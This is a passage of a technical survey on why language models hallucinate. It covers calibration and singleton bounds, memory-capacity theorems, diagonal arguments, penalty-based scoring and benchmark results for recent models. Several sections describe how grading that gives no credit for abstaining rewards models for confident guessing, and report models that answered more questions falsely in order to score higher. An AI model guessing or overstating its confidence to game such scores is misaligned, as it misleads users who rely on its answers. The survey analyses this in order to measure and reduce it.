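Here S is the share of singletons among n training documents, M is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of facts and H is the number of plausible falsehoods. The last term allows for an unlucky sample and is about 0.0002 for a billion documents.

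The term with F and H allows for guesses that happen to be right, and it is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. If a lunch could consist of any of 1,000 foods at any of 1,000 places, each fact has 999,999 falsehoods, and the term is 0.0003. For birthdays the term is 300/364, or 0.82, so at this level of confidence the bound is uninformative unless singletons make up more than 82% of the documents. At 90% confidence the 300 becomes 30, and the term for birthdays falls to 0.08.

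The most important quantity is the miscalibration, M, which Kalai and Vempala measure over whole statements because calibration over single words means little. Old models that predicted each word from the previous two were naturally calibrated word by word, but they mostly produced gibberish. To find M, Kalai and Vempala group statements that the model gives similar probabilities, then compare each group's total probability with how often its statements occur in real documents.

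For example, a model that only repeats its training documents never generates a false statement. In the birthday case, it gives 100% of its probability to people who account for only 82% of real documents. M is then at least 0.18, which cancels S. The bound therefore allows a model that makes no errors, but such a model must poorly predict which birthdays real documents mention.

The minimum error rate for a calibrated model can't be much higher than the share of singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training documents. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that memorizes every fact in its documents and spreads the remaining probability evenly over all unseen statements. This program is almost perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is no higher than the share of singletons.

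The proof also assumes that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Real facts are rarely this arbitrary. For example, a document that gives Einstein's birthday rules out the other 364 dates. Kalai and Vempala allow for some unevenness of this kind, but this requires a larger correction. Other facts are much more predictable. Some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learns their habits will make fewer errors than the bound implies. Many facts are only partly predictable. A person's name, for instance, gives some information about their nationality but almost none about their birthday.

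Many facts probably appear only once even in a collection the size of the web, because developers try to remove duplicates and much of the web consists of unremarkable material such as the minutes of public meetings. In many kinds of data, the share of items that appear once also stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

### Why generating is harder than judging

Kalai and colleagues later derived a similar bound from a more general result. They compare generating statements with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in their test come from the training distribution, which contains only valid statements. The other half are drawn uniformly at random from all plausible errors.

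Any language model can take this test. If there are E plausible errors, we count the model as judging a statement valid when it gives the statement a probability above 1/E. With V valid statements,

generation error rate ≥ 2 × test error rate − V/E − δ

The calibration term δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives the statements above the threshold and their total share of the training distribution.

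Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There is one valid statement and 364 errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all. It classifies the false dates correctly and the true one incorrectly. The true date makes up half of the test, so the error rate is 50%. Since no date is above the threshold, δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. If the model generates a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

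The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Each false statement above it adds 1/(2E) to the test error rate, but the model generates that statement with probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much.

The model's mistakes on the test below the threshold are the valid statements it rejects. Suppose these make up 30% of the training distribution. A model with a δ of zero also gives 30% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Very little of that 30% can go to valid statements, because there are only V of them and each gets at most 1/E, so the rest must go to errors.

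Training should keep δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling all the probabilities above the threshold would reduce the log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues gave the same reason for calibration. A small δ is a weaker requirement than full calibration because it concerns only one threshold. Many assistants may not meet even this requirement, so we may learn little about them from the bound.

Kalai and colleagues also allow a model to reply "I don't know" and count that as valid. This doesn't remove the minimum error rate for base models. Suppose 80% of the training examples on a question give an answer and 20% say the answer is unknown. A model that always says it doesn't know makes no errors, but it gives this reply a probability of 100% instead of 20%, so δ is 0.8. A calibrated base model declines to answer only as often as its documents do, however little information it has, though later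 training can change this.

For arbitrary facts, the version with questions and abstentions holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and S is now the share of them that contain the only answer to a question. This bound works much better for birthdays, because the allowance for lucky guesses is 2/364, or about 0.005, instead of 0.82. If S is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the minimum error rate is 18.9% with a billion examples but only 7.7% with a million, because the estimate is less certain with fewer examples.

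The test also covers errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. For example, a model that predicts each word from the previous two receives only "out of" as input when completing either "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", so if the two phrases are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. More documents wouldn't help, but a model that uses the whole sentence could avoid the error. Many mistakes of modern models may likewise happen because they represent the task poorly. Kalai and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 reliably counts the letters in a word by spelling it out, while DeepSeek-V3 does not.

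### Statements outside the training data

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, look for a simpler condition than calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it assigns to statements outside its training data. Since those data contain no errors, every false statement is an innovation. Almost every innovation is also false under two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that facts are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

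If there are at most K facts and U unseen statements, the probability that an unseen statement is true is at most K/U. With a million facts and ten billion unseen statements, that is 1 in 10,000. A model that assigns any probability to unseen statements will therefore almost certainly assign some to false ones.

The same reasoning leads to two bounds on the error rate. If g is the innovation rate, then with at least 99% probability,

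error rate ≥ g × (1 − 100 × K/U)

In the example, at least 99% of the model's new output is false. The other bound is much lower but holds with a probability of at least 1 − K/U, which is 99.99% here:

error rate ≥ g/(K + 1)

Das and Srivastava prove this by considering how the model distributes probability over new statements. If it gives no new statement more than g/(K + 1), the K facts cannot account for all of that probability, so some goes to falsehoods. If it gives a new statement more than g/(K + 1), that statement is almost certainly false.

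These bounds don't require calibration, so they also apply to assistants. Combining them with calibration can give a minimum based on the missing facts, but the result is much weaker. A calibrated model may give the same probability to every statement in a group, even if some are more common than others in real documents, as long as the group's total is right. In the worst case, a group contains K facts from the training data and one missing fact that accounts for all of the group's real occurrences. If the model spreads the probability evenly, the missing fact gets only 1/(K + 1) of it.

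The following table compares the bounds at 99% confidence for a perfectly calibrated model. We assume a million equally common facts, ten billion unseen statements and a million training documents. About 36.8% of future documents will then contain a fact missing from the training data. For the last row, we also assume that 36.8% of the model's output is new.

| Bound | Correction | Minimum error rate |
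|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala, if unseen statements are equally likely to be true | Subtract 10,000 | None |
| Kalai and Vempala, if they also have equal expected frequencies | Subtract 0.02 | 34.8% |
| Das and Srivastava, from the missing facts | Divide by about a million | 0.00004% |
| Das and Srivastava, from the innovation rate | Multiply by 0.99 | 36.4% |

The first row is empty because its correction grows with the number of documents. Das and Srivastava show that even a very large collection wouldn't eliminate errors as long as the model still says new things. In this example, their bound from the missing facts is too low to matter in practice. The innovation bound is much higher, but it requires measuring how much of the model's output is new.

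The proof's main weakness is its definition of a fact, which is any statement that the source of the training documents could have produced. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. Hallucination in this sense is closer to a lack of support than to falsehood. The standard of support is also strict, since a correct inference from two Wikipedia articles would count as a hallucination if no article stated it. Models often write new sentences, and many of these restate or combine things in their training data. For such sentences, the proof relies mostly on the assumption that nearly everything new is false.

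Das and Srivastava tested the link on 2,350 short customer reviews. They trained simple models that choose each word from the previous one to six words, then had a person and four language models judge whether the generated texts could be reviews. The share judged not to be reviews closely tracked the innovation rate. But a garbled sentence can fail this test without making any false claim. In a second experiment with 10,000 short biographies, which repeated a setup by Miao and Kearns, the innovation rate and the error rate were identical. As the researchers acknowledge, the biographies had so little structure that a new combination of details was very unlikely to be right.

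### A memory too small for the facts

The singleton bound doesn't explain some well-known fabrications. Models have often invented references to articles and books, but most real references appear in several places, such as catalogues, CVs and other papers. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need for a model to invent references, and suggest that limited capacity may be one cause.

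Guo and Li (2026) analyze this cause in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They treat the model as a memory that must distinguish a set of known facts from a much larger number of other plausible statements. The model scores each statement from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be one of the facts. Everything outside the set counts as false, which removes the problem of missing information because the model only has to recognize what it has learned and reject the rest.

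Their main result is a rate-distortion theorem, a type of theorem that gives the smallest memory needed to keep errors below a chosen level. If P(x) is the share of facts that receive score x and Q(x) is the share of falsehoods that receive it, the model needs at least

Σ_x P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

bits per fact. This sum is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is larger when the scores separate facts from falsehoods more clearly. The theorem holds in the limit where facts are a vanishing share of plausible statements, and Guo and Li prove that a memory of this size is also sufficient.

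A long list of random rules, each of which accepts any given statement with probability 1/1,024, shows where the formula comes from. About one rule in 1,024 accepts a particular fact, and recording that rule's position in the list takes about ten bits. About one rule in a million accepts two particular facts, and recording its position takes about twenty bits. Recording a rule that accepts every fact therefore takes about ten bits per fact, but the rule also accepts about one falsehood in 1,024. In the formula, the score that means "accept" has P = 1 and Q = 1/1,024, which gives log₂ 1,024 = 10.

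Guo and Li prove that, for log loss, the memory that uses the fewest bits always gives the same score to all facts and to a fraction q of falsehoods, and gives the remaining falsehoods a score of zero. It uses log₂(1/q) bits per fact, so q depends only on the number of bits available per fact.

A model with too little memory can achieve a lower loss by accepting some falsehoods than by forgetting some facts. Suppose it has two bits per fact, and that training gives equal weight to the average loss on facts and the average loss on falsehoods. The best use of that memory is to accept all the facts and a quarter of the falsehoods. The best score for everything it accepts is then 0.8, and the two losses add up to 0.63. If the model instead spent four bits on each of half the facts and forgot the others, its losses would add up to 1.09 even with the best possible scores. A model with no memory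 would score everything at 0.5, for a total of 1.39. Forgetting increases the loss because the model can't distinguish forgotten facts from the falsehoods it rejects. Giving them all a low score causes a large loss on the forgotten facts, while a higher score increases the loss on every rejected falsehood.

This preference depends on log loss. When the model only has to accept or reject statements, it can also save memory by forgetting some facts. By Guo and Li's formula, recognizing all the facts while accepting one falsehood in 1,000 takes about 10 bits per fact. At the same rate of false acceptance, recognizing 90% of the facts takes 8.5 bits per fact, and recognizing half takes 4. A developer who considers false acceptances worse than forgetting can therefore choose a smaller memory without making the model accept more falsehoods.

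Guo and Li describe accepted falsehoods as confident hallucinations. No threshold on the score can remove them without also removing all the facts, because both have the same score. But that score isn't always high. It is 0.8 in the example because facts and falsehoods carry equal weight. If falsehoods carried 100 times as much weight, most accepted statements would be false, and the best score for everything accepted would be about 0.04. The theorem shows that the model can't distinguish some falsehoods from facts, but the model need not be overconfident about them.

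To test the theorem, Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The largest had about two parameters per string. Every model scored some false strings as high as the true ones. The model with one parameter per string used only about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for its losses. Giving the true strings more weight in training made the models accept more false ones.

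They repeated the test with Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with two billion parameters. They kept its original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights to recognize 10,000 numbers. The numbers were either random or real ISBNs, which identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic opening digits and correct check digits, so the model couldn't reject them by their form. Memory use was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but didn't measurably reduce the memory needed.

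These experiments support the theorem where its conditions hold, but their models learned from statements labeled true or false, whereas pretraining mostly provides text to imitate. The theorem can explain an invented reference only if a model also relies on something like this recognition test when it writes. The studies of name recognition in Claude and other models make that plausible, since they found that a familiar name can lead to a fabricated answer.

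### Whether memory is really short

Guo and Li give two reasons why a language model may have little room for facts, even with billions of parameters. Common training methods discourage pure memorization because it tends to make models worse on new text. Models also learn grammar and other general patterns first, because these reduce the loss far more than a single arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, and only the remaining capacity is available for such facts.

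Pan and colleagues trained models on 400,000 invented personal profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was right about only 40% of the people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong, and it wrote fluent false profiles instead of declining to answer. Missing information can't explain these errors, because all of these people appeared in training more than once.

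But the number of parameters isn't always the limit. A complete list of 10,000 random 13-digit numbers takes about 31 bits per number, and a model that stored it would make no errors. The larger of the two sets of weights added to Qwen had 208,896 parameters. If each had held two bits, as in the small transformers, they would have held about 42 bits per number, more than enough for the list. The model used only about 3.5 bits per number, and with so little memory even an ideal scheme would accept about 9% of the false numbers. Guo and Li attribute the low figure to the added weights, which can adjust the original model only in limited ways.

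The theorem also implies that a model needs unlimited memory to eliminate false acceptances, unless it rejects everything. This holds only in the limiting case, where the number of possible falsehoods per fact grows without end. Many real questions have a limited number of answers. If each person has exactly one birthday and the model is asked only about people it has learned about, it can store the dates without error in 8.5 bits per person. The random rule uses ten bits and would still accept at least one of the 364 false dates for about 30% of people.

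The developer therefore partly determines how much of a model's memory goes to a kind of fact. The developer can increase that amount by training the model further on those facts, or make it almost irrelevant by having the model consult a database when answering.

### False statements and accounts that don't balance

These bounds all count false statements, though the innovation framework defines a fact loosely. The auction theorem and the two theorems about gaps instead concern accounts of how components influence an answer, and those accounts can fail to balance even when the answer is true.

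A model can also make false statements without combining information. Kalai and Vempala's memorizing program could be a single lookup table, with no competing components or averaged forecasts, and it would still make false statements at close to the rate of singletons. It stores every fact separately and is wrong only about facts that the documents omit, so its errors don't come from blending documents.

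In Guo and Li's model, combining information does cause the errors. A single memory has to cover all the facts, and a rule short enough to store that accepts every fact will also accept some falsehoods. More memory would reduce these errors but would not supply a birthday that appears in no document.

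## Whether errors can be made rare

A proof that a model must make some errors usually doesn't show how often it makes them. The singleton bound gives a minimum rate for calibrated models, but arguments from computability give none, so those arguments are consistent with one false answer in three or one in ten billion. The rate that users see depends on what they ask, how much the model has learned about it, and whether the model declines to answer when it has learned too little.

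### A ground truth that contradicts every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a trained model as a computable function, a procedure that takes any string of text and returns another after finitely many steps. The ground truth is also a function, with one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from the ground truth on at least one input. Training can use any finite number of examples, all of them correct, so the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable doesn't depend on a shortage of data.

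The proof constructs its ground truth by diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor originally used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a class of models that a computer program can list one by one. All current language models belong to such a class, because their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. We can then put the models in rows and the questions in columns, here with invented numbers as answers:

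| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **3** | 8 | 5 |
| Model 1 | 3 | **6** | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 6 | **9** |
| Ground truth | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The ground truth for each question is the number on the diagonal plus 1, so model 2 is wrong about question 2, although it is right about question 0. Each stage of a model's training has its own row, so further training moves the model to another row that also contains an error.

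To produce infinitely many errors, the ground truth has to differ on each question from the answers of all the models listed up to that point. Setting it to one more than the largest of those answers gives 4, 9 and 10. Model 0 is then wrong about every question, and model 1 is wrong from question 1 onward.

A program can compute this ground truth by running the listed models and adding 1. That program answers every question correctly, but it isn't on the list. To cover any computable model, Xu and colleagues apply the proof to a list that contains only that model. This shows that for each model there is a possible world in which it fails. No single computable ground truth could make every model fail, since a model that computed it would make no errors.

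### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it. They construct a single ground truth, which no program can compute, such that every computable model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. But they point out that an infinite set of inputs can have a very small probability. Suppose a user asks question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, halving each time. A model that is wrong about every question after question 20 makes infinitely many errors, but the user encounters one about once in a million questions.

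Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training method can push the probability of an error below any level above zero, whatever the ground truth and however often people ask each question. They make three assumptions:

- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions that users will ask.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable. A question can have several acceptable answers.
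- There is enough training data.

Their proof uses simple memorization. The program stores every training question with its answer, repeats the answer if the question comes up again, and otherwise returns an empty string. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many shorter ones, so a large enough collection will include almost everything users ask. The proof works even if an empty reply counts as an error.

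The weakness is that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, their formula requires more than 10^30 examples. They acknowledge that the number can be huge, and show that no method could do much better in the worst case without further assumptions. Natural language has a lot of structure that a model can learn, so real models should need far less data. Developers also can't tell in advance how much data is enough unless they know how quickly long questions become rare.

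The reply succeeds against the diagonal argument, but it doesn't show that errors will be rare with the data developers have. At realistic sizes, many questions will be new to the model, and the statistical bounds on unseen facts still apply. The first assumption also fails when people ask about events after training.

Suzuki and colleagues compare their result to a standard theorem about data compression. Engineers can give short codes to typical messages and accept a tiny risk of losing an unusual one. The researchers recognize that whether a similar risk is acceptable for a language model depends on how the model is used. Their measure weights each question by how often people ask it, so an error on a rare but dangerous question hardly affects the total.

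### Allowing a fixed share of errors

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) ask what an algorithm can achieve if it may keep making errors at a limited rate. In their game, an adversary chooses a "language" (any infinite set of strings) from a collection that the algorithm knows. We can think of each language as all the true statements in one possible world. At every step, the adversary reveals a new string from the chosen language, and the algorithm has to produce another one that the adversary hasn't revealed yet.

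In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can eventually stop making errors in this game if the collection is countable, which means that its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Panigrahi and colleagues relax the goal. An algorithm has a hallucination rate of at most β if

limsup (errors in the first t steps) / t ≤ β

as t grows without end. The limsup is the highest level that the share of errors keeps returning to. Even a rate of zero allows infinitely many errors. An algorithm that is wrong at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 errors in its first million steps, or 0.1%, and this share keeps falling toward zero.

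The researchers prove that tolerating errors makes some otherwise impossible collections manageable, even when the hallucination rate must be zero. For any rate above zero, such as 10%, there is a collection that an algorithm can handle at that rate but no lower. They also construct a collection for which tolerance doesn't help, because the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

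Allowing an algorithm to make more errors doesn't always let it cover more of the language. Panigrahi and colleagues measure this coverage, called breadth, as the share of the target language that the algorithm eventually produces. For any breadth up to one half and any β above zero, they construct a collection in which both values are the best possible, so an algorithm can't improve either by accepting a worse value of the other.

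Counting errors by step can also mislead. An algorithm could state one truth 99 times, then one new falsehood, and repeat this pattern with a different truth each time. Its hallucination rate would be 1%, but half of its distinct statements would be false. The researchers therefore repeat their analysis for algorithms that can't repeat a string, and again find collections for every rate.

These theorems give little information about a real model's error rate, because the minimum rate is above zero only for uncountable collections of languages. If each possible language could be described by a computer program, the collection would be countable, and the algorithm would need to make only finitely many errors. The algorithm in the theorems also chooses what to say, whereas a language model has to respond to a particular question. The results do show that the rate of "unavoidable" errors can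 be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on what the algorithm has to learn.

### Why models guess

None of these three frameworks includes a general option to decline to answer. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as an error, and so do Suzuki and colleagues unless it is on the list of acceptable answers. In the game that Panigrahi and colleagues study, the algorithm must produce a string at every step.

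Kalai and colleagues count declining to answer as a valid response, so they consider hallucination inevitable only for base models. They argue that later training often fails to teach models to decline because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A search tool doesn't remove this incentive, because a guess still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing.

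"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Model A declines to answer the other 40. Model B guesses on them and gets 4 right. Ordinary grading ranks model B higher, by 64 points to 60, although 36 of its 100 answers are false.

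Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors and stating the rule in each question's instructions. The test sets a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

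The table shows the expected score for answering at several levels of confidence.

| Probability of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3, model A still scores 60, while model B scores 64 − 108 = −44.

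Several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers, as have specialized hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want such penalties in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because a few separate tests can't outweigh many that reward guessing. They also want the tests to state the threshold, so that one model can adapt its behavior and do well under all the penalties. With a hidden threshold, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others.

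### What caution costs

The obvious objection is that a model that often declines is less useful. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 70% on another 30, and 20% on the last 30. If it knows these probabilities, the expected results are as follows:

| Threshold | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 59 | 11 | 30 |
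| 0.75 | 38 | 2 | 60 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 prevents 24 false answers and loses only 6 correct ones. Raising it again to 0.75 prevents 9 more false answers but loses 21 correct ones. By then the wild guesses are already gone, so the model has to withhold answers that are probably right.

The scoring rule discourages excessive caution, since a model that always declines scores zero. A model can also leave out only the details it is unsure of. If asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, it could say "sometime in autumn", which is true and more helpful than a refusal. Kalai and colleagues see the broader goal as giving the most useful response that meets the required confidence.

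A more serious difficulty is that a model's confidence has to match its accuracy. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answers to a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. With a penalty of 3, it would gain an average of 0.2 points per answer if its confidence were accurate, but it actually loses 0.6. The instructions don't stop it from answering, because its confidence is above the threshold. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this kind of overconfidence is common after further training.

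Kalai and colleagues propose a test of what they call behavioral calibration. An auditor gives the model the same questions with different confidence thresholds and compares its accuracy and error rates. If the model judges its confidence well, it should decline to answer more often as the threshold rises, and at a threshold of 0.75, more than 75% of the answers it gives should be right. The model doesn't have to state a percentage, which it may do badly. The researchers leave open whether existing models would pass.

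Training with such penalties would also reward models for judging their confidence more accurately, since overconfidence would lower their scores. However, it can't help with falsehoods that a model can't distinguish from facts. If many training documents repeat the same mistake, a model's confidence in it may be high enough to pass any threshold.

The scoring rule is also crude, as Kalai and colleagues admit. It treats a wrong middle name and a wrong drug dose as equally bad, and a biography with one false date as equal to a biography with ten. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, but that harm varies between users and applications. A model can also be confident in its answer but fail because it misunderstood the question, such as by discussing cellphones when the user meant landlines.

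### False and declined answers in recent models

A benchmark has to count false answers separately from declined ones to show whether models have become more reliable, and an accuracy score doesn't do this. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reported early results from Google's FACTS benchmark, on which Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, at 68.8%. The article concluded that even the best model gets facts wrong about a third of the time, which follows only if the model never declined to answer. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on questions without web search, and a model would get that score whether it answered all the other questions falsely or declined them all.

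*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that does make the distinction, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones, and declined questions count as zero. This matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% confident.

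The company behind the test, Artificial Analysis, also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = false / (false + partial + declined)

The denominator of the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. A model that gives 98 correct answers and 2 false ones has a rate of 100%, because it declined no questions. A model that gives 50 false answers and declines the other 50 questions has a rate of 50%.

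Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). At its highest effort setting, it leads the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and therefore about 12% incorrectly, and it declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate by the formula above is 12/21, or about 57%.

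The next table compares it with three earlier models from 2026. The percentages of false and declined answers are calculated from the published accuracy and either the net score or the hallucination rate. The last column shows the score each model would have received for the same answers with a penalty of 3.

| Model | Test version | Correct | False | Declined or partial | Net score | With penalty 3 |
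|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 | −1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | −4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 43 |

Errors have fallen considerably in a year. When the test launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus came first, and even the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of the questions correctly, so it must have answered nearly as many incorrectly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the next leader, Gemini 3 Pro, answered more questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 88%, meaning that it rarely declined to answer when it didn't have the correct answer.

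The scores for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 aren't directly comparable, because version 1.1 of the test dropped questions that had become too easy. That change lowered most models' scores, so it is unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's higher score. Leaked questions are also unlikely to explain high scores in general, because across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

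Fable 5.2 had a lower error rate than Fable 5.1 because it answered more questions correctly. The share of declined or partial answers stayed at about 9%. Greater knowledge can therefore reduce errors without the model answering fewer questions.

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, by contrast, correct answers rose by 1.8 percentage points and false answers rose by about the same amount. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. The two increases canceled out in the net score, but with a penalty of 3 for each false answer, Fable 5.1 would have done worse than Fable 5. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, also declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

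Claude Opus 5 also became more likely to guess. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, although its overall test result improved by 7 points. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer gives developers little reason to prevent guesses that are right about half the time.

Google's newest models are much more cautious. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% on version 1.1, so it answered at most about 4% of all the questions falsely. That caution comes with fewer correct answers. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, at different effort settings, and the lowest of them is 64. Gemini 4 Argon's net score can be no higher than that, so its accuracy is at most about 66%, which is at least 13 points below Fable 5.2's best.

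Which of the two is more reliable depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 scores higher. With a penalty of 3, its score falls to 43, and Gemini 4 Argon would score higher with any accuracy above about 49%. A user who can easily check the answers may prefer Fable 5.2, while one who can't may prefer a model that declines more often.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that declined or only partly answered nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

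These figures also don't show how often models make errors in everyday use, because the test consists of difficult questions. Developers' own figures can be much lower, but they depend on the test and how the developer runs it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Within about three hours, the company changed this to 2% and lowered the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said its corrections were meant to give the best estimate of how the available models perform.

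## Checking an answer against supplied evidence

A low average error rate doesn't show whether a particular answer is false, so users and developers would like a way to check each answer automatically. Checking the model's internal activity can help, because it often differs between recalling a fact and making one up, but it can't guarantee that an answer is true. Checking an answer against supplied documents can give a definite result in some settings, but only about whether the documents support the answer, not whether it is true.

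### Why internal signals can't guarantee truth

Karpowicz argues for this limit on the grounds that an answer's truth depends on facts outside the model, and no quantity computed from the model's weights and activity takes those facts as input. Suppose a model finished training in June, and a user asks who won an election in November. The weights, prompt and internal activity are the same whichever candidate won, so any signal computed from them has the same value whether the model's answer is true or false.

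Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, derive a similar limit. Their example is a question about what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, an honest model should report its conclusion. If it doesn't, the model should decline to answer. Suppose the model must respond correctly with a probability of at least 90% in each case. A model that receives only the question behaves the same way in both cases, so it would have to report a conclusion at least 90% of the time and decline at least 90% of the time, which is impossible. The same is true for any required probability above 50%.

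The proof keeps the model fixed while the facts change. In practice, a study that exists usually leaves traces in the training documents, so if the facts were different, the model's weights would probably be different too. The limit applies only when the facts could have been different without changing anything the model learned or received. It is a worst-case result, and internal signals may still be right most of the time.

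If the model also receives documents, the contradiction disappears, because the documents can differ between the two cases. Mason and Anand argue that the problem then arises in training. A supervisor who doesn't have the resources to check a claim has to give it the same reward whether it is true or invented, so the reward can't teach the model to distinguish the two. But a model could learn the distinction from claims that are easy to check and apply it to others. The proof doesn't account for this kind of generalization.

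### What a detector can learn from examples

A separate program could also learn to detect false statements from examples. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a game like the one Panigrahi and colleagues used. An adversary reveals the true statements of one possible world (a "language") one by one, and the possible languages form a numbered list. The detector can check whether the model would produce a given statement, and whether a statement belongs to a given language on the list. After each step, it outputs a verdict on whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if its verdict eventually becomes correct and stays correct.

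Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed if and only if an algorithm could work out, from the same examples, which language the adversary chose. Earlier research showed that, for most collections of languages, no algorithm can do this.

A small example shows why. Suppose the statements are whole numbers, and the true ones are either all the numbers or only those from 1 up to some limit. The model produces every number, so it is free of errors only if all the numbers are true. The adversary reveals 1 repeatedly until the detector judges that the model makes errors, which it must eventually do because 1 may be the only true statement. The adversary then repeats 2 until the detector gives the same verdict, then 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model makes no errors, but the detector keeps returning to the wrong verdict.

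Detection is easier for some collections. If the true statements are all the multiples of an unknown number, the smallest number revealed will eventually be that number, which identifies the language. Detection is therefore possible by Karbasi and colleagues' own theorem. They mistakenly present this collection as one where it is impossible, but the mistake affects only their illustration.

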